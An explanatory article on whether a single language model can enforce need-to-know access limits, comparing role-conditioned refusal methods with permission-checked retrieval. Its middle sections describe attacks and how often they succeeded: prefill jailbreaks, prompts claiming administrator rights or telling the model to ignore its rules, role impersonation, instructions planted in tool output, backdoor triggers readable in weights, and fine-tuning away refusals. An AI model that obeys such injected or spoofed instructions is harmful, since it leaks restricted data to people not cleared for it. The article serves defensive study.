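# Can a single AI model enforce need-to-know boundaries among its users?

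## One model, many users with different permissions

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read or change what. Large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and write replies to requests, have made an old problem in that field harder. An organization usually wants one model to serve everybody, from the nurse to the billing clerk or from the new analyst to the head of the agency, but these people are not all allowed to learn the same things. The organization therefore wants a need-to-know boundary, a rule that users may learn a piece of information only if their work requires it, whatever their rank. AI developers want something similar on a larger scale, since the same model may answer a vaccine researcher and an anonymous stranger. Whether a single model can enforce such a boundary is disputed.

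Intelligence agencies apply the strictest version of the need-to-know rule. *These startups are racing to make AI safe ...* (German, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, in which an Iraq specialist uses an AI assistant that has learned every secret the agency holds. The specialist has no need to see what covert sources report about Chinese military technology, but could ask the assistant for the real names of all the agency's sources in some Asian country. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond says. He now runs a company that sells part of the solution, but the concern is valid regardless of his commercial interest.

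In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans, described by a US defense official, to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks could read such material to answer a question but did not learn from it. Under the plan, training would take place in accredited data centers on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. Trials with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first.

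Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports that the public would have no access to the military copy of a model. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thought the main danger was that Defense Department staff could get answers their clearance does not cover if the whole department shared that copy.

Later news has been about deployment and does not settle whether training on classified data went ahead. In May 2026 the Pentagon approved eight firms to run their AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks*, 2026). At the end of August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. The military ChatGPT keeps users' data in its own environment and does not train on it, according to *The Pentagon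 is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT ...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An October pilot will have AI help manage the classification process itself (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

### How a database keeps a secret

According to The IT Law Wiki, a person who wants access to classified information in the United States generally has to show eligibility to the agency's head, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Clearance is the eligibility part, meaning that the agency has vetted the person for material up to a certain level. Need-to-know is a separate requirement, so an Iraq specialist with the highest clearance may still have no need to see the China file. Behind both is a broader principle in computer security called least privilege, which says that each user and each program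 should have only the permissions the task requires.

Companies mostly enforce need-to-know with role-based access control, which grants permissions to roles, such as nurse or clerk, and gives users the permissions of their role. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) adds clearance levels. In its design, each user has exactly one clearance level and can hold several roles, each document has exactly one level, and the system keeps a map from roles to documents. An access control list stores the same kind of information in a record attached to a document or system, naming who may read it.

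Roles do not capture everything. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, a paper on securing AI assistants for regulated industries, rejects them as the primary rule because a role carries no notion of how sensitive a piece of data is. Metere prefers the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic formal model of confidentiality. Leaving aside caveats about release, every person and every document in it has a label with two parts, a numeric rank ℓ and a set of compartments C. A person with label *a* may read a document with label *b* only if

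ℓ(a) ≥ ℓ(b) and C(b) ⊆ C(a).

Comparing ranks tests clearance, and comparing sets of compartments can enforce need-to-know. For example, the Iraq specialist might have rank 3 and the compartment set {Iraq}, while the report on Chinese technology has rank 2 and the set {China}. The specialist's rank is high enough for the report, but the system withholds it because {China} is not contained in {Iraq}.

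A database can enforce this rule exactly, because a fixed check controls access to each record. When a logged-in user requests a record, a short piece of code compares the user's label with the record's and returns either the record or an error. Charm, lies and repeated attempts don't change the comparison. Access control can still fail if someone mislabels a file, an administrator forgets to close a former colleague's account, or a thief gets a password. These are errors in the information the organization supplies to the check, and an auditor can look for them in the lists and logs.

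Under Bell–LaPadula, a text that combines two documents takes the higher of their ranks and all the compartments of both. By the same rule, all output from a model trained on every file in the agency carries the top rank and every compartment, so only someone with access to everything may read any of it. Anyone who wants to share such a model widely needs a reason to treat its answers more leniently.

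### Where a model's knowledge can sit

An assistant built on a language model can draw on information from four places, and the options for placing a permission check vary considerably among them.

| Place | How information gets there | Where a check can go |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts billions of numbers to fit the training text | Before training, on the choice of text |
| Retrieved documents | A search at question time copies passages into the model's input | Between the search and the library, document by document |
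| Conversation | The user types, pastes or uploads it, or the system carries it over from an earlier session | On who may open or continue the conversation |
| Tools | The model calls a database, mailbox or other program and receives the result | At the tool, if the call runs with the user's own permissions |

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights, without being shown a document. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents when a user asks a question and placing them in the model's input. Documents in a library keep their labels, so the ordinary database check still works on them. Parametric knowledge has no such labels, because training adjusts the same weights slightly for each passage and leaves no separate entry for the China report that someone could mark {China}. The model also doesn't fetch the report in a separate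 step while composing an answer, so there is no point at which a program could stop it and compare labels.

Models can reproduce some training passages word for word but retain almost nothing of others, so German goes too far in writing that the right prompting could extract any confidential file in the training data. Özgür and Uygun point to the New York Times lawsuit over ChatGPT as evidence that users can sometimes retrieve training documents verbatim. They ask what would follow if a NATO employee cleared for Confidential material extracted a Secret document from a custom model in the same way. The organization would have trouble estimating its exposure, since nobody can list beforehand which passages the model has memorized.

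In German's article, Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the choice of whether to leave the material out altogether a catch-22, because an assistant with too little information cannot do its job. Experience with the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, offers some anecdotal support. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who says that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a commercial model. One reason the official gave was that GenAI.mil cannot access the inbox.

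### Noninterference

For a boundary to hold in the strictest sense, the restricted information must make no difference at all to what an uncleared user sees. Computer scientists call this noninterference: what an uncleared user sees would be the same if the restricted information did not exist. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982 for ordinary computer systems. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the version for models has to compare probabilities. Write D for the permitted data, R for the restricted data and u for a user without access to R. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every question q and every possible answer y,

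P(y | q, u, D and R) = P(y | q, u, D).

The left side describes a system built with the restricted data, and the right side describes the same system built without it. Here q can stand for a whole conversation, including any documents and tool results.

The equation forbids revealing that a secret exists, as well as reciting it. Suppose a clerk asks about a project that only the board knows about. A model trained on the board's papers replies that it cannot discuss the matter, while a model without those papers would have replied that it has no information. The clerk learns from the first reply that the project exists, even though the reply gives no details.

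Shared weights don't guarantee need-to-know boundaries, as an example with two documents shows. Suppose a firm has document A, open to all staff, which lists a clerk's pay as 40,000, and document B, restricted to the finance office, which lists the director's pay as 200,000. The firm trains a model with a single weight w, representing typical pay, by minimizing squared error. Training on document A alone minimizes (w − 40,000)² and gives w = 40,000. Training on both documents minimizes (w − 40,000)² + (w − 200,000)² and gives w = 120,000, so the restricted document changes the weight that all users share.

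Suppose a clerk innocently asks what people at the firm typically earn. A filter that blocks questions about the director would not block this one. The model answers 120,000, but without document B it would have answered 40,000, so noninterference fails. A clerk who has read document A and knows how the training works can also compute the director's exact pay, 2 × 120,000 − 40,000 = 200,000. If the firm had trained the model on document A alone and kept document B in a library that only the finance office could open, the answer the clerk received would not have depended on document B.

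A real model has billions of weights and is trained on millions of documents, and usually nobody can undo the sum that neatly. It can also take the user's role as an input and learn to behave differently for each role. Training may sometimes find weights that make the model's answers to clerks depend very little on document B. But the training objective rewards good answers on the training examples. It doesn't force the two sides of the equation to match on every question a clerk might ask, so someone would have to establish that separately.

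An organization may not need exact equality, so it helps to measure the gap. Let δ be the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any set of answers. If an observer starts at even odds and sees one answer, their probability of correctly guessing whether the restricted data went into the system is at most (1 + δ)/2. With δ = 0.02, that is 51 percent, barely better than chance. But the gap can grow to as much as nδ over n separate answers, so after 50 answers the bound reaches 100 percent.

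### Confidential facts and dangerous expertise

People use "restricted knowledge" to mean two different things. One is confidential facts, such as an informant's name, a patient's diagnosis, or the terms of a merger. A model usually can't work out such facts from general knowledge, and a model that was never trained on them loses little else. Their owner can often identify the records that contain them, which gives R in the equation a clear meaning.

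Dangerous expertise, such as the virology that would help someone make a pathogen worse or the skill of breaking into computer networks, is mostly available in textbooks, papers and public code. It also overlaps with the everyday work of doctors and network defenders, and a capable model might reconstruct a missing piece of it from permitted science. It is therefore hard to say which documents belong in R, and a more useful measure is what an unvetted person can accomplish with the model's help. Leaking a single name can do all the harm there is to do, whereas a single paragraph of virology may not help anyone much. A method that protects confidential facts well may therefore do badly at restricting dangerous expertise, or the reverse.

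### Errors and adversaries

For both goals, a boundary can fail in two ways. The model can answer a user who isn't allowed the information (a false permit) or refuse a user who is (a false refusal). The false permit rate is the share of forbidden requests that the model answers, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. The two rates should be read together, because a model that refuses every request has no false permits.

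A buyer who resents other refusals will probably also resent those that enforce need-to-know boundaries. Contract papers that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) contain a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's military model. The clause is not specifically about need-to-know, and OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract includes it.

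The false permit rate also depends heavily on who is asking. The mildest adversary is the curious user, who asks a forbidden question plainly and gives up when the model declines. A low rate protects well against such users, but if they ask 2,000 forbidden questions a day, a rate of 1 percent still means 20 disclosures a day.

A persistent user can reword a request, claim a different role, or use software to generate attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, this is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. Real attempts are not independent. A model may keep refusing on one topic however often somebody asks, and a user who learns from each failure can succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Still, a model's average performance on ordinary questions is a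 poor guide to how well it will resist a persistent user. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does having someone read the logs.

Some users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, for instance through a service that the developer sells. They can try to train away the model's refusals instead of searching for prompts that get past them. Protection against these users therefore depends on whether the knowledge is still in the model's weights. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for any effort, by prompting or further training, to bring out knowledge that a model does not readily show.

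Anyone who has the model's weights, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them, can run the model without the developer's identity checks, server filters, attempt limits or logs. They can also inspect the model's inner workings and fine-tune it as often as their budget allows. This lets them keep trying to extract whatever information the weights contain, but they cannot access a separate document library unless somebody stole that too.

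### Five views

There are five competing proposals for enforcing need-to-know boundaries. The first is role-conditioned refusal, which trains the model to answer according to the user's role, so that it tells a nurse things it won't tell a clerk. The second keeps restricted knowledge out of the model's weights and retrieves it only for users with permission, as the managed retrieval systems sold by government contractors already do. The third gives each group its own weights, either as a separate model or as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an operator can switch on or off over a shared model. The fourth, meant for dangerous expertise, removes that expertise from the general model, either by data filtering, which leaves the material out of training, or by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. The fifth keeps all the knowledge in one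 capable model and puts identity checks and filters around it, as AI developers do in trusted access programs, which give vetted users a more capable or less restricted service.

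## The case for training the model to answer by role

Suppose two hospital employees ask the same model what a patient's biopsy showed. The clinician treating her needs to know whether she has cancer, but the billing clerk needs only the date and type of procedure to send the insurer a claim. Supporters of role-conditioned refusal think one set of weights can serve both employees if the model learns to consider who is asking.

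One argument for training a single model to answer by role is cost. A hospital could run an unrestricted model for clinicians and a restricted one for clerks, but *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) points out that it would then pay for two training runs, two datasets and storage for two models. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers would have to fit each version to its user group's rules as well as to general safety standards. If each employee either has or lacks each of ten permissions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a hospital could not maintain a separate model for each.

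Supporters also want the policy to follow the meaning of a question. An access control list can keep the pathology report from the clerk, but it does nothing about an email in the shared scheduling folder that mentions chemotherapy, or about parametric knowledge, which has no labels. A model that has learned the policy could in principle recognize a question about the diagnosis however the clerk words it and wherever the answer comes from. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about documents already in the model's input, noting that ordinary access control decides what reaches the model but not how the model uses it.

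A model trained to answer by role can also give partial answers, such as telling the clerk the date but leaving out the diagnosis. A filter that checks the finished reply can block it or black out particular fields, but it can't write a better one. Liu and colleagues expect that a general model's replies will often mix public and restricted knowledge, so a filter would block many replies to questions that the model could have answered from public knowledge alone.

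To teach this, developers need pairs of training examples that differ only in the role signal, meaning whatever tells the model who is asking. An invented pair for the hospital might look like this:

| | Clinician | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Role signal | Treating clinician | Billing clerk |
| Question | What did the biopsy on March 3 show? | What did the biopsy on March 3 show? |
| Preferred reply | It showed a malignant tumor, 14 mm across. | The needle biopsy took place on March 3. I can't share the result with billing staff. |
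| Rejected reply | The needle biopsy took place on March 3. I can't share the result with billing staff. | It showed a malignant tumor, 14 mm across. |

Because the question is the same in both columns, the model has to use the role signal, not the topic, to decide which reply to prefer. Researchers have tried several kinds of signal, from a secret password to a direct change in the model's internal calculations.

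### A secret key

SudoLM, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions on a privileged topic when its input contains a key and to refuse them otherwise. The key is ten random tokens, the word pieces that a model reads. For authorized users, it goes into the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions at the start of the input. The model's owner is using the same technique that attackers use to plant backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger phrase switches on.

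The training method is direct preference optimization, which rewards a model for favoring one reply over another. Let x be the question, λ the key, y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. For a privileged question with the key present, training minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [f(y₊ | λ, x) / f₀(y₊ | λ, x)] − β log [f(y₋ | λ, x) / f₀(y₋ | λ, x)] ).

Here f is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and f₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before this training. The constant β sets how strongly the method weighs departures from the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training makes the clinician's answer ten times as likely and the refusal a tenth as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about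 0.49. For the clerk, the key is missing, so the two replies swap places. SudoLM's own training data contains only full answers and flat refusals, so it doesn't teach the partial reply in the table.

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM on three Llama models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. To test restrictions on a broad topic, they used about 7,320 questions from an online medical forum, holding back a fifth for evaluation. To test restrictions on specific secrets, they used TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors, and made the facts about 20 of them privileged. Authorized users lost very little. On the medical questions, Llama 3 with the key scored 92.5 out of 100, against 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material.

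On TOFU, the Llama 3 version had a false permit rate of about 11 percent, meaning that it answered about 11 percent of the forbidden requests from unauthorized users. Its precision was still 98.88 percent, so almost all the answers it gave were to permitted requests, but the test had 4,000 permitted requests and only 400 forbidden ones. The model answered 95.3 percent of the permitted requests, or 3,812, which at that precision implies about 43 answers to forbidden ones. The same calculation gives a false permit rate of 17 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version.

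On the medical questions, all three models had a false permit rate below 1 percent. Medicine is easy to tell apart from other subjects, but questions about a protected author look like questions about a public one, so the model has to remember which names are restricted. A hospital's or an intelligence agency's confidential facts are more like the facts about protected authors, because they resemble facts that aren't restricted.

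Liu and colleagues tried only one attack, guessing the key. They made up ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. Blind guessing is hopeless anyway, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens. Trying keys that differ from the real one by a token or two would be more informative. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated malicious backdoors in models. Those backdoors differ from SudoLM's, but the result is a reason to doubt that only the exact key will work.

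### A signal in the wording

The similarly named sudoLLM hides the role signal in the wording of the question. After a user logs in, a small language model paraphrases each question before the main model receives it. Saha and colleagues randomly split about 41,000 of the small model's less common tokens into two lists, one for trusted experts and one for laypeople. Both groups share the most common words. When the small model paraphrases for an expert, the software subtracts 10 from the score of each token on the laypeople's list, which cuts its odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In one physics question, the expert's version uses "essential" where the layperson's uses "necessary". A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but the main model can learn to detect it.

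Saha and colleagues wrote expert and layperson versions of 2,000 legal, 2,000 medical and 2,000 trivia questions, which gave them 12,000 training examples. In these examples, experts got answers to everything, while laypeople got refusals on law and medicine. The developer's terms of service ruled out fine-tuning on dangerous topics. The main models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The project cost about $1,700 in fees and used 100 hours of computing on graphics processors.

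| Test | GPT-4o: laypeople refused | GPT-4o: experts answered | GPT-4.1-mini: laypeople refused | GPT-4.1-mini: experts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations, as in training | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 100% | 94.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Legal tasks (LegalBench) | 100% | 84.8% | 98.0% | 94.8% |

GPT-4o kept the boundary on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, though it wrongly refused experts on 15 percent of the legal tasks. GPT-4.1-mini gave laypeople answers to more than a third of the medical exam questions. Saha and colleagues say their method "fails closed", meaning the model refuses when in doubt, but this describes GPT-4o much better than GPT-4.1-mini.

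SudoLLM also tested a version of GPT-4o trained on the original questions, with the user's name in the prompt as the role signal. It refused laypeople on only 1 percent of the medical exam questions, so the hidden signal seems to help a great deal. But in the published instructions, only those for the hidden-signal version explicitly tell the model to refuse laypeople's multiple-choice questions on medicine and law. The medical exam is multiple-choice, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction.

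Saha and colleagues tried an attack that gives the model the opening of a forbidden answer and asks it to continue. It succeeded against GPT-4o in about 0.5 percent of attempts, compared with 7 to 21 percent when the model had only written instructions. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded 23 to 44 percent of the time. When they repeated the attack on GPT-4o with questions in the expert's wording, it succeeded 93 percent of the time. The model uses the signal, so the protection depends on the software that adds it.

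### A written permission check

In *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the role signal is a readable list of the user's permission labels in the system prompt. The model must write a short check before it replies. For the clerk, it might write that the question concerns cancer results, that the user has only billing permission, and that the two don't match. The model then refuses.

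If X is the whole input, T the written check and Y the reply, the model's output has the probability

π(Y, T | X) = π(T | X) · π(Y | X, T).

Training is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the responses shown in good examples. The examples cover users with the right label, users with the wrong label and members of the public, who have no label. The wrong-label examples matter because the model could otherwise learn to answer anyone who has a label.

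A request passes if the user has every label it requires. The Bell–LaPadula model compares compartments in the same way. However, a database relies on somebody to label each file in advance, whereas here the language model works out which labels a question needs, which supports the argument about meaning. Only that step requires a language model. Once the model has written down the labels, a line of ordinary code could compare them with the user's without error.

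Li and colleagues tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. One was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Others covered 57 academic subjects, documents with their titles as labels, and commands to a phone. The models refused unauthorized users nearly 100 percent of the time on all five datasets. For authorized users, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 67.8 percent of the WMDP questions correctly, compared with 68.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. On the 57 subjects, it scored 62.9 percent, compared with 69.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. It may have scored lower there because, with so many labels, it sometimes picked the wrong one and refused a permitted question.

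The attacks included handwritten prompts, persuasive rewordings by another model, and an automated search that refined its prompts using the target's replies. When the user had the wrong label, none succeeded more than 0.3 percent of the time on WMDP. Oddly, the smallest model did worse against users with no label, who got past it in up to 9 percent of attempts. These figures come from a crude test that counted any reply containing the word "Sorry" as a refusal, so an apology followed by the forbidden answer would have counted as a success for the method.

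Li and colleagues also built their own version of SudoLM for comparison. Even without an attack, it answered 79 to 100 percent of the WMDP questions from users with the wrong permission. SudoLM's original design has only two access levels, with the key and without, so it isn't surprising that it fails to distinguish a chemist from a biologist. The copy may also have been poor, since the Llama version answered only 24 percent of authorized WMDP questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

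In a further experiment, they inserted a false mismatch into an authorized user's written check. The refusal rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, which is good evidence that the reply depends on the check. An attacker would instead want to get a false match into an unauthorized user's check.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Two closely related methods change the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next, without changing its weights. Sun and colleagues gave models the same medical questions with different permissions stated in the prompt, and found that the activations formed a separate cluster for each permission. Most of the difference was in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80 percent of it.

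Their method, Permit, makes its changes in a small space of this kind. Let h be the activations at one layer. A matrix R projects them down to 32 numbers, z = Rh. For permission level k, the software replaces z with Wₖz + bₖ and carries the difference back to the full set of activations:

h′ = h + α Rᵀ (Wₖz + bₖ − z).

All levels share the matrix R, and each has its own small W and b. Training adjusts only these, using questions, documents and the right reply for each level. The constant α sets the strength of the change. At 0.5, leaks were rare and answers stayed useful, but stronger settings began to suppress permitted information too. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four levels, the method adds only about 135,000 parameters.

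The dataset contains roughly 16,000 hospital documents for four professions, and Sun and colleagues defined four permission levels for each profession. They scored answers by F1, which combines how much of the permitted information an answer contains with how much of the answer is correct.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Llama 3.1 8B: replies that leak | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: replies that leak |
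|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 0.853 | 96.8% | 0.773 | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.832 | 9.0% | 0.538 | 42.2% |
| Permit | 0.828 | 0.0% | 0.804 | 2.5% |

With Llama, Permit removed the leaks with almost no loss of quality. The test had about 300 questions per level, so a true leak rate of around 1 percent could still produce zero leaks at one level. The scoring counted only exact matches with restricted text, so it would have missed a diagnosis that the model had reworded. Sun and colleagues then tried prompts that claimed administrator rights or told the model to ignore its rules. Leaks rose to 1 percent with Permit and to 14 percent with rules in the prompt.

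Permit also gives the clearest example of partial answers. Sun and colleagues asked for one patient's personal details at all four levels. At the lowest level, the model replied only that the visit was about health. It gave her age, sex and symptoms at the second level, gave her name at the third, and added her address and telephone number at the top. A filter that only blocks replies could not do this. However, the top-level reply left out her ID number, which the researchers had requested, and reported a suspected growth as a diagnosis.

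Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, get by without any training. They run sample questions for each permission through the model and average the resulting activations, which gives an "anchor" for that permission. When a user asks something, the software measures how far the activations are from the user's own anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software adds

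v = 0.6 (c − h) − 0.02 Σⱼ (cⱼ − h),

where c is the user's own anchor and the cⱼ are the anchors of permissions the user lacks. In one dimension, suppose the activation is at 10, the user's anchor at 0 and a forbidden anchor at 12. Then v = −6 − 0.04 = −6.04, and the activation moves to 3.96, much closer to what the user may know.

The researchers tested this training on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 11,000 invented questions about a company with five departments. Their measure of restricted terms in replies fell from 1.8–3.3 percent with rules in the prompt to 0.5–0.9 percent with training. Another model scored how well the replies met the user's permitted needs. Those scores were about the same as with rules in the prompt for two models and lower for the third, Gemma.

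Prompts that impersonated another role succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time against models trained to answer by role, compared with about 30 percent against written rules. If attempts were independent, a user with a 9.3 percent success rate would still have a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. Zhang and colleagues also tested only single questions, and say that their method doesn't track what a user pieces together over a longer conversation.

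### Who supplies the role signal

All these methods assume that the role signal is authentic, so they work as intended only if the system adds it after checking the user's identity. Zhang and colleagues explicitly rule out stolen credentials and impersonation. Saha and colleagues present sudoLLM as an additional layer of security but write that it adds nothing if a password leaks. Sun and colleagues take the user's permission level as given. A clerk who logs in as a clinician will get the clinician's answers, just as with a database.

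Liu and colleagues come closest to breaking this rule, because they describe authorized users adding the key to the system prompt themselves. A hospital would do better to keep the key on its server and insert it after login. The key's position also matters. A version of the model trained with the key in the user's message treated it as garbled foreign text and tried to translate it.

Inserting the signal on the server doesn't fully solve the problem if the signal is text. A model receives the system prompt, the user's words and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Markers that only the software can produce show where each message starts, and a model that relied only on them could always identify the source of each message.

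Current models don't rely on them alone. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, planted requests in tool output and made them look like messages from the user. In their own test environment, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 72.5 percent of the planted requests, and every other model carried out more than 95 percent. On a standard benchmark, Claude Opus 5 followed 30 percent of malicious requests when they were planted and 29 percent when they came from the real user. The attackers could insert any characters, which some real tools would prevent.

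Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside several models and found that writing style mattered more than role markers in how the models identified the source of text. Text in a user's style still registered as 76 to 88 percent user-like when it was marked as coming from a tool. Training may not fix this, since a model can pass its tests by learning a shortcut that works on the training data. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) studies this problem in models that have to tell system instructions from user input, and improves separation by changing the tokens' position numbers.

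These experiments tested whether models could tell users from tools or operators, and none of them involved forging a clinician's permissions. Still, a model that mistakes a web page for its user might also mistake a line in a document for the hospital's permission label. Chain-of-Authorization seems the most vulnerable because its labels are part of the text. With sudoLLM, the software paraphrases everything users type, so they can't imitate the expert's wording, but retrieved documents would need to be paraphrased too. Permit and Activation-Space Anchored Access Control have an advantage because the software chooses the change to the activations directly, so no text can forge that choice. A user can still try to write a prompt that overcomes the change.

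An authentic signal doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) found that their models nearly always rejected obvious outsiders but caught only about 70 percent of subtler mismatches.

### Leaked keys and changed roles

One leak is enough to compromise a shared SudoLM key. If 200 clinicians know the key and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. The model's response to the key is part of its weights, so to replace the key, the hospital has to train the model to respond to a new one and refuse when given the old one. Any old copies of the weights will still respond to the old key. If the key stays on the server, no clinician needs to know it, and the hospital can end someone's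 access by closing their account.

Stolen weights may reveal part of the key. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared small fine-tuned models with the originals and correctly identified one token of the hidden trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect models. The largest models in the study had about half a billion parameters, and the method discards short word fragments, so it might miss much of a random key. Even with one token known, a ten-token key for Llama 2 would still have about 10⁴⁰ possible values. A key's owner could also hide the trace, since Khilar found that an extra penalty during training defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. However, thieves who can fine-tune the model may not need the key at all. Researchers study this possibility with password-locked models, which hide an ability until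 given a password.

Roles also change without any theft. One employee's new job is usually easy to handle, but changing what a whole role may learn is harder, for example if the hospital decides to let clerks see diagnoses.

| Method | An employee changes jobs | The hospital changes a role's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Stop inserting the key; retrain if the employee knows it | Retrain |
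| sudoLLM | Switch the account to the other word list | Retrain |
| Chain-of-Authorization | Edit the account's labels | Edit the role's labels if the existing ones fit; otherwise retrain |
| Permit | Select another level's W and b | Train a new W and b; a full training run took about two hours on one graphics processor |
| Activation-Space Anchored Access Control | Select another anchor | Average the activations from new sample questions |

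After retraining, the hospital would have to measure false permits and false refusals again for every role, because new examples for clerks can also change what the model tells nurses. With Permit, the nurses' answers stay the same if the hospital keeps the shared matrix R fixed and trains only the clerks' own W and b.

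## The case for keeping restricted knowledge outside the model

Supporters of keeping restricted knowledge outside the model want to train it only on what all its users may know. Restricted material stays in a document library, and the model receives it at question time, after an ordinary permission check, with no change to its weights. If a hospital decides to let clerks see diagnoses, an administrator edits the library's access list and the next search follows it. A model trained to answer by role may need retraining to make the same change.

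### Checking everyone in the conversation

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, defend the strictest version of this view. They work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on part of their proposal. They argue that only a deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict for the same user and document, can guarantee that restricted data stays restricted. Other defenses work only some of the time. For example, a filter on the model's replies can look for credit card numbers, but it can't detect whether an answer to Bob drew on a file he isn't allowed to open.

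Bhatt and colleagues also reject differential privacy, which adds randomness to training to limit the influence of any single record. That limit weakens quickly as the number of related records grows, and a company's pay policy may appear in hundreds of related files. If one record can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε, then k records can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 for one record but about 22,000 for 100 records. Adding enough randomness to protect all the related records would ruin the model.

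The rule they propose covers everyone in an interaction, not only the person typing. If U is the set of participants and A(d) is the set of people on document d's access list, the model may use d only if

U ⊆ A(d).

In their main example, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, whose email contains a hidden request for a project's revenue. The assistant finds the figure, $7 million, in Alice's files and drafts a friendly note that reveals it by suggesting a meeting on May 7. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. A filter would have trouble catching this, because Alice's manager might ask for the same figure for good reasons. Under the participant rule, Bob's motives don't matter. He isn't on the revenue file's list, so the file stays out of the model's input unless Alice explicitly agrees to share it.

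Under this rule, when Alice writes to someone outside the company, her assistant can use hardly any internal documents without asking her first. If it asks 30 times a day, she will probably start agreeing without reading the requests, and the guarantee will then depend on her attention.

### From question to answer

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe a retrieval system that checks permissions, built on open-source software called OGX. In a hospital, a system of this kind would work as follows:

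1. When staff add a document, the software cuts it into short passages and copies the document's permission label onto each one. It also computes an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together.
2. The clerk logs in, and the hospital's identity service supplies her roles.
3. The software uses those roles to determine which passages she may read.
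4. It searches those passages for the ones whose embeddings are closest to her question's.
5. It puts the passages it finds into the model's input, along with the question.
6. The model answers, and the server logs who asked and what the search returned.

In symbols, the search returns the set

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where D is the library, q the question, u the user and θ a cutoff for relevance. Only the first condition depends on the question. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a similar design, never reads the request at all, so no wording can persuade it. Chain-of-Authorization does the opposite and has the language model work out which permissions a question needs.

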